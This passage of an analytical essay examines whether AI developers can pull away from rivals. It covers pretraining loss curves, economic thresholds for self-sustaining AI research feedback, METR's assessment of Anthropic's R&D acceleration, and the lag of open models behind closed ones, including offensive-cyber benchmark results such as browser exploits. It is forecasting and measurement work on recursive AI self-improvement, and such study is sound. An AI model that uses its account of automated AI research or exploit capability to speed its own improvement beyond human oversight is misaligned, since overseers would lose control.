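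Two formulas already in use make it plausible that smaller falls in loss will bring larger leaps near the floor, as Pachocki expects. The scaling law says that the distance to the floor, $L - E$, shrinks as a power of compute. Ho and colleagues' equation says that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Together they give

$$\text{capability} = -\frac{k}{\alpha}\ln(L - E) + \text{constant}$$

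Capability rises by the same amount each time a developer halves the distance between a model's loss and the floor. As loss gets closer to the floor, a smaller fall produces the same gain. The gain from the next fall therefore depends on where the floor is. The table compares the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, which has already happened, with a further fall from 0.76 to 0.69, which is less than half the size.

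| Assumed floor | Distance removed, 0.91 to 0.76 | Distance removed, 0.76 to 0.69 | Gain from the second fall compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 9% | 54% |
| 0.40 | 29% | 19% | 62% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 64% | 118% |

The smaller fall in loss brings the larger gain in capability only if the floor is above about 0.63. It brings more gain per unit of loss in every row, as Pachocki says, but we can infer little about sudden divergence from this. In this formula, capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and the leaps look large because the same increase in compute reduces loss by less near the floor. A follower on the same curve would make the same leaps after the same lag. The gap would open suddenly only if the formula failed near the floor and abilities arrived faster than compute could explain.

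Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists both the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index that Kaplan published in December.

| Model | Loss | Index score | Points gained per 0.01 fall in loss since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | 10.1 |
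| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 7.3 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 | 5.8 |

The last column falls, whereas it would rise if smaller falls in loss were bringing larger leaps in ability. This doesn't refute Pachocki, because 16 months passed between the first two models, and in that time Anthropic greatly improved its reinforcement learning, which raised the score without changing the loss. Anthropic's loss may also still be far from its floor. But Anthropic is the only other developer with a published series, and that series doesn't yet show the pattern he expects.

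### What loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning is also the main reason to doubt that loss can measure the gap between two developers. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149, which shows how much reinforcement learning can add. At five points per doubling of task length, that difference would correspond to tasks about 21 times as long. His own company's models follow the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at the same loss of 0.279.

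Loss doesn't reliably rank similar models. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5 had a worse loss, 0.243, but scored higher, at 177.4. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is probably strong, but a rival with a higher loss may be stronger.

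This also complicates the mathematics example, because OpenAI doesn't claim to have held its later training constant while loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so a lower loss and better mathematics would appear together even if neither caused the other. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

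OpenAI based its measurements on a small amount of text, all from its own code, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The small sample makes each value less certain, but OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76.

A leak of test data into the training data would be more serious. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including a single copy of a test set can push a model's loss below the lowest loss achievable with clean data. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI. But the risk is higher than usual when a company tests models on its own code and later models may have learned from related code.

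OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Tokens that hold more text are harder to predict, which raises the loss. If the new tokens held 5% more text and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale. The tokenizer change could then be hiding some progress in the flat stretch of the chart. It came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026.

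Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, began to fall faster in 2026, though Anthropic measures it on different data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series and put the bend in February. According to 机器之心, METR also found that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index did not speed up as much. If loss consistently tracked ability, the two should have accelerated together.

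Comparisons of companies by loss could become less reliable if governments or the companies themselves set limits based on it. Kaplan argues, according to 机器之心, that a developer could make its loss look higher without weakening the finished product, either by changing how it ends pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't choose products for their low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. A rival that seemed well behind might then be equally capable.

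OpenAI could test the threshold in mathematics more cleanly by taking its base models with losses between 0.90 and 0.76, giving each one the same reinforcement learning, and counting how many of a fixed set of problems each one solves in the same number of attempts. A gradual rise would suggest that the burst of results came from all-or-nothing scoring and large steps between models. A jump between two neighbouring models would be much stronger evidence that a small lead in pretraining can suddenly become a large lead in ability, especially if repeat runs with different seeds also showed it.

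## Whether AI research done by AI can carry one developer away from the rest

A developer that reaches a new ability first usually keeps it to itself for only a few months. The developer can stay ahead for longer if the ability speeds up its own research more than its rivals'. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and help to run their experiments, so some of this feedback already exists. Economists and mathematicians have worked out how strong the feedback has to be before progress accelerates without outside help. METR published a study of the feedback at Anthropic in November 2026. But feedback strong enough to speed up the whole field can still leave the gaps between developers unchanged, or shrink them.

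### When progress speeds itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. It states the condition for this in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

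Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capability of the models. $A$ affects $\dot{A}$ in two ways. Past improvements change how hard the next ones are to find, usually for the worse. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help to find further improvements. The strength of this second loop is the product of its two steps, and progress accelerates by itself when the two loops add up to more than one:

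$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

If efficiency rises by 1% and improvements then arrive more than 1% faster, the percentage growth rate of efficiency goes up. Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. If models became more useful in research, so that 1% more capability sped up improvement by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

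In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first loop is well below one, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. AI could escape this because its products can do some of the research. But even full automation might not be enough if good ideas become harder to find faster than better models can make up for it.

### A threshold of 15% a point

Nobody can yet measure all these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

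$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$R$ is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and chips for experiments. The first factor is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about 1. The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. The middle factor is the percentage increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, and it has to exceed about 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

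The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

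Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high, but the threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a guess published in Epoch AI's newsletter, the first factor is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster, each unit of it achieved less, which would raise the threshold. The comparison therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. The gain per point has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

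A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and making it free reduces it by a factor of 2. A developer that entered a growth spurt first would pull ahead and then slow down while its rivals were still going through theirs.

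In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. They estimate how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if the answer is more than one. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. These estimates cover the field's software as a whole and would be the same whether one company or five took part.

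### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI research:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, G}{\sigma}$$

$G$ is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and integration into the next model. $\sigma$ is how quickly research gets harder as the field advances. If the combined value of these three quantities is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, and if it is below 1, the effects of the improvement fade.

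If $G$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a company that can use 40% of the potential gain has a reproduction number of 0.8. If it learns to use 60%, perhaps by checking AI-written code faster, the number rises to 1.2, and the company has crossed the threshold without a better model. Two companies with equally capable systems could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold, and benchmark scores would not show the difference.

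In the basic version of the model, spending more on research does not change the reproduction number, because it speeds up progress but also means reaching the harder problems sooner. Progress can therefore be very fast below the threshold, and a company that has just crossed it may at first look no different from before.

The speed of amplification also depends on how long an improvement takes to reach the next model. If this takes $\tau$ years, the growth rate of an extra improvement can't exceed $\ln\mathcal{R}/\tau$. With a reproduction number of 1.3, the improvement takes at least 16 months to double on a six-month cycle and at least eight months on a three-month cycle. Sudden divergence within one model generation is therefore unlikely unless the reproduction number is far above 1. Amplification also ends if research becomes hard enough to bring the reproduction number back below 1.

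### Two developers

Burtsev extends the model to several developers that learn from one another, and the case of two identical developers can be worked out by hand. Let $a$ be each developer's own reproduction number, and let $b$ measure the spillover, the effect of one developer's improvement on the other's research, on the same scale. Ignore delays. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are small amounts by which the two developers are ahead of a shared path, then

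$$\dot{x}_1 = k\left[(a-1)x_1 + b\,x_2\right], \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k\left[(a-1)x_2 + b\,x_1\right]$$

The constant $k$ depends on the pace of research, and the $-1$ represents the drag from research getting harder. Adding the equations describes joint progress, and subtracting them describes the gap:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_1+x_2) = k(a+b-1)(x_1+x_2), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x_1-x_2) = k(a-b-1)(x_1-x_2)$$

Joint progress amplifies when $a+b$ exceeds one, but the gap grows only when $a-b$ does. Spillover helps the field and works against the leader.

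The gap is on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to a ratio of capabilities. Dividing it by the speed at which both developers are moving gives the time lag. The gap grows at the rate $k(a-b-1)$. If nothing else changes the pace of research, the speed grows at the rate $k(a+b-1)$, so the lag grows at the rate $k(a-b-1) - k(a+b-1) = -2kb$. The table gives all three growth rates as multiples of $k$.

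| Own feedback $a$ | Spillover $b$ | Joint progress | Gap in capability | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 1.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

With 0.8 and 0.4, neither developer would accelerate alone, but together they do, and the gap between them shrinks. With 1.3 and 0.1, the gap grows. Strong feedback isn't enough to make the gap grow, since at 1.3 and 0.5 each developer could accelerate by itself and the gap still shrinks.

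Even with values of 1.3 and 0.1, the follower's lag in months shrinks while the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows. With no spillover, the lag stays constant, as it does for any two developers on the same path. The lag grows only in the last row, where the leader's progress harms the follower's research, even though neither developer would accelerate alone.

Real developers aren't identical. Suppose one has feedback of 1.3 and the other 0.7, perhaps because the second developer's models are worse at coding. With a spillover of 0.1, the effects of any new improvement eventually become about six times as large at the stronger developer as at the weaker one. With a spillover of 0.4, they become only twice as large. Differences in how well developers use AI can therefore create a gap between them, but spillover limits its size.

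Cunningham and colleagues warn that large gaps in power could open between companies that differ only slightly in technical skill. Their models contain a single developer, so they don't show when this would happen. The two-developer calculation suggests that such gaps would require either feedback well above one and very little spillover, or some way for the leader to hold its rivals back.

### Revenue that buys chips

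Customers are the most likely source of negative spillover, because two companies can use the same idea but can't both spend the same subscription payment. A company with a better model sells more, spends the money on chips, and uses them to build its next model. If its new customers came from a rival, the rival can afford fewer chips.

Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and assume that 1% more income buys 1% more new compute. Given their estimate of how compute affects capability, the loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if each point of capability raises a company's income by about 15%.

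According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8x so far in 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x.

If a company's models improve by about 16 points a year, tenfold annual revenue growth works out to 15% per point. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so its revenue narrowly passes the test. OpenAI's revenue would pass only if its models improved by no more than about eight to ten points a year.

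This calculation overstates the loop's strength because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Some of the growth came from companies slowly getting used to AI, and some of Anthropic's probably came at OpenAI's expense. Revenue also doesn't yet limit spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for research largely with investors' money, so a follower can keep buying chips as long as investors expect it to catch up. Google can also draw on money from its other businesses.

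The revenue figures don't show a leader pulling away either. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI but grew about three times as fast, which at first narrowed the revenue gap. The loop that protects a leader while it has the best product also helps a follower overtake it once the follower's product is better.

### How far chips limit the research

Automated researchers can propose experiments much faster than a company can run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments. If every new idea needs a test on thousands of chips, a million additional automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for compute.

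In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily researchers can replace chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, researchers and chips work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and cars. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra researchers make up for missing chips.

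When Whitfill and Wu compared research labour with total research compute, they found an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means researchers could easily replace chips. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could run at the size of the newest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means researchers could hardly replace chips at all. Each of these experiments needs more compute every year, so the number that could be run grew much more slowly than the supply of chips.

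The two answers imply very different amounts of research output. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI makes research labour 100 times as productive while the number of chips stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.6, a standard formula gives research output about 35 times as high. If it is zero, output doesn't rise at all. We can't tell from the data which is right, because nobody knows how many experiments need a model near full size. Magic's researchers found that many changes that help tiny models don't help large ones, which suggests that at least some experiments need a model near full size.

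If chips are the bottleneck, having slightly better AI researchers gains a developer little, and the gap between developers mostly follows their supplies of compute. If research labour can replace chips, the developer with the best AI researchers gains much more, and a rival can't close the gap just by matching its spending on hardware.

Better algorithms may also need more chips before they help much. Since some past improvements, such as the transformer, saved much more compute at large scale, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an algorithm has no further benefit until training runs reach a certain size. Automated research could then produce excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. The first to benefit would be whoever had the chips for the largest runs, even if another company had found the algorithm.

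### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far from inside a developer. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and Anthropic's spending on its own AI agents.

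On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's model scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has therefore made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The estimate rests partly on models the company hasn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's technical report for Haiku 5.5, which didn't include the newest of these models, gave 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the data from public models alone could still fit a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace.

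The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic has about doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Less clearly defined work may have improved more slowly, because the index is skewed towards tasks with easily checked answers.

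METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As a result, METR says, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR takes no payment for its work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free use of their models.

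METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This would be important evidence that chips aren't holding research back, but METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion. The supporting analysis has been redacted.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

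Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since employees answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

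Even taken at face value, a doubling would meet the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored at most about five points higher. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored 9.5 points higher in November than Fable 5 had in June. If the models in the polls were about that far apart, the gain was about 7% a point, close to the earlier estimate.

The evidence from the amount of code written is also mixed. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

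Individual gains from AI lead to smaller gains in a company's overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* earlier estimated that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only part of what research needs, and better algorithms are only part of progress.

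Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to separate labour from compute:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With research compute fixed, labour has to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. If research compute also doubles, labour only has to become twice as productive. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how much the compute for experiments grew, because the two are separate. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, and there is too little public evidence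 to show how many it bought.

If research compute accounts for half or more of the speed-up, a rival with enough money can buy much of the same advantage. The rival would need a comparable model if AI accounts for most of it, and Anthropic's best models aren't for sale.

### What other developers report

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, at least until October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

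Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). Google DeepMind's feedback may have strengthened quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing faster releases rather than faster growth in ability. He gave no measurements, so the October report is the stronger evidence.

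If AI speeds up Anthropic's research much more than Google DeepMind's, the lag between the two companies could grow. *My picture of the present in AI* described such a difference as likely because Google DeepMind's models were worse at coding and machine-learning research. But it also raised the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models as part of a deal for compute. A company that gives rivals access to its models shares some of the research speedup with them, although it can keep its newest model for itself.

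OpenAI's evidence is its record of pretraining loss. In METR's analysis of that record, Cotra and Denain found that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute brings ever smaller falls in loss, so something other than steady compute growth must explain the speedup.

AI research done by AI is one possible cause of the acceleration, but OpenAI mainly credits its long-term investments in research and compute. The earlier period was also unusually slow, so even a return to the normal pace would look like a large acceleration. Still, OpenAI thinks AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

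In a December 2026 post, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Outside estimates had usually been higher, so a rival that judged Anthropic by its training compute would have underestimated how much it gained from better methods. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If researchers need many chips to find more efficient methods, a developer can't rely on clever methods alone to keep up.

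The companies measure different things and have reasons to present them differently. During METR's study, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive was calling for an industry-wide slowdown. METR saw internal data and reached its own conclusions, so the evidence that AI now makes a real contribution to AI progress is fairly strong. There is much less evidence that this contribution differs greatly between the leading developers.

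### What a doubled pace means for rivals

Suppose two developers are level, and one starts to improve 1.9 times as fast while the other keeps its old pace. After a year, the faster one has made almost 23 months of progress at the old pace, and the slower one needs nearly 11 more months to reach the same point. A gap of that size would count as sudden divergence if a model generation lasted about a year.

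But a rival that starts behind may speed up too. If it speeds up when it reaches the level of ability at which the leader did, its lag ends up the same as it was at the start. If both speed up on the same date, perhaps because both start using the same coding tools, its lag shrinks. In all these cases, an observer inside the leading company would measure the company's pace as 1.9 times what it was before.

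In METR's study, Anthropic's better models appear to speed up its research, so one condition for compounding may be met. The study doesn't show that Anthropic is gaining on other developers, though the lower estimate of 1.4 from data that include other companies is some evidence that Anthropic sped up more than they did. But METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration was a return to a more normal pace.

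A doubled pace also doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. AI might double the speed of research once and then speed it up no further, as a better programming language might. For $a$ to exceed one, each further gain in ability has to add enough research speed to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Measuring that takes several generations of models, and METR could observe only about a year of clear acceleration.

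Anthropic evidently believes that its discoveries would help its rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap". If he is right, the potential spillover is large, and secrecy is limiting how much of it occurs. In the two-developer model, that lowers $b$, which slows the field and helps the leader keep its lead.

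Secrecy also makes outsiders slower to see a gap opening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on July 15 may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration at the time. METR published both findings in November, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more unreleased models.

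## How far apart AI developers have been and how followers catch up

METR could see from Anthropic's records that the company was speeding up, but finding out whether its rivals are falling behind requires running the same tests on many developers' models over several years. The longest-running comparisons of this kind are between open-weight and closed models, because anyone can test a model they can download.

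Open models mostly come from followers and closed ones from leaders. Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 came from an American company. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai now make many of the strongest open models. Since 2023, Chinese models, open or closed, have been an average of seven months behind the leading American ones, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

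### Three months in 2025, four in 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about 3.5 months since January 2023 (margin of error 1.1 to 5.3 months), or 7 points on its index (0 to 14 points). To get the lag in months, Epoch AI plotted the best open score and the best closed score over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The lag varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time.

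Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by four months and 8 points from January to May 2026, and described this as slightly larger than before. But it had changed its method, and now took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

The two rules can give very different lags. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and remained the top model until February 2024. Under the old rule, DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind, counting from GPT-4's release. Under the new rule, DeepSeek-V2 would have been at most about two months behind when it came out, because GPT-4 had only recently lost the top spot. The rise from three months to four is also well within the first estimate's margin of error, so it's very weak evidence that the lag grew.

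### How 8 points can equal four months

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take almost seven months rather than four.

Most of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the average lag to six months. Eight points in six months is 16 points a year, which is close to the trend.

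The measured lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on whether small score differences count as ties. K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind if scores are compared directly. If a deficit of two or three points counts as a tie, K2.6 was level with both Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Those models lost the lead on February 5, so the lag was only two and a half months. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. K2.6's gap to the leading model then grew from about 6 points to about 8, but its lag in months hardly changed.

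### Tests whose questions developers haven't seen

Followers look further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing some score, such as 40%, and an open model passing the same score. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and have grown since.

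CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a similar difference for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek reported results that were about level with those of models two months old. CAISI used tests it had chosen in advance, including two that were not public, and concluded that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
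|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Public tests can make a follower's model look better than it is. Test questions may leak into the training data, or the developer may keep adjusting the model until the scores look good. Even when neither happens, developers tend to train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and a follower trying to prove itself has more reason to do so. Public tests also tend to be older and easier, and those in the first two rows of the table leave little room for a gap to show.

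Private tests also have problems. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly and make them look worse than they are. CAISI avoided this by running V4 itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's results. The leading developers may also have seen some "private" questions, since OpenAI had access to much of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. CAISI also gave equal weight to five fields, so V4's poor results in hacking and visual puzzles lowered its overall score considerably. In mathematics alone, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6.

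Still, six to ten months is probably a better estimate of the overall lag in spring 2026 than four months. Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap, partly because open models do worse on private benchmarks.

### The gap in hacking

Among individual abilities, cybersecurity has the most detailed record of the gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has more confidence in the result from the short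 tasks because there are many more of them.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study that put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The study also found that the length of hacking tasks models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. According to Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3's scores in October 2026 matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The list also gives a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

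AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was the next test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. But a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the strongest models took full control of the target about 20 times, while K3 never did.

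This looks like a threshold. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and it made progress on the earlier stages of many exploits but completed none. The gap may not have lasted long. By the end of October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The two tests used different browsers and can't be compared directly, but only about six months after the closed models' jump, an open model could complete at least some attacks of a kind that K3 had failed at in July.

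scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes the more general point that a model can catch up in programming and remain behind in other areas. The question of how far China is behind has no single answer in a month when one Chinese model is ahead at web design and can't complete a browser exploit.

### How long leaders have stayed ahead

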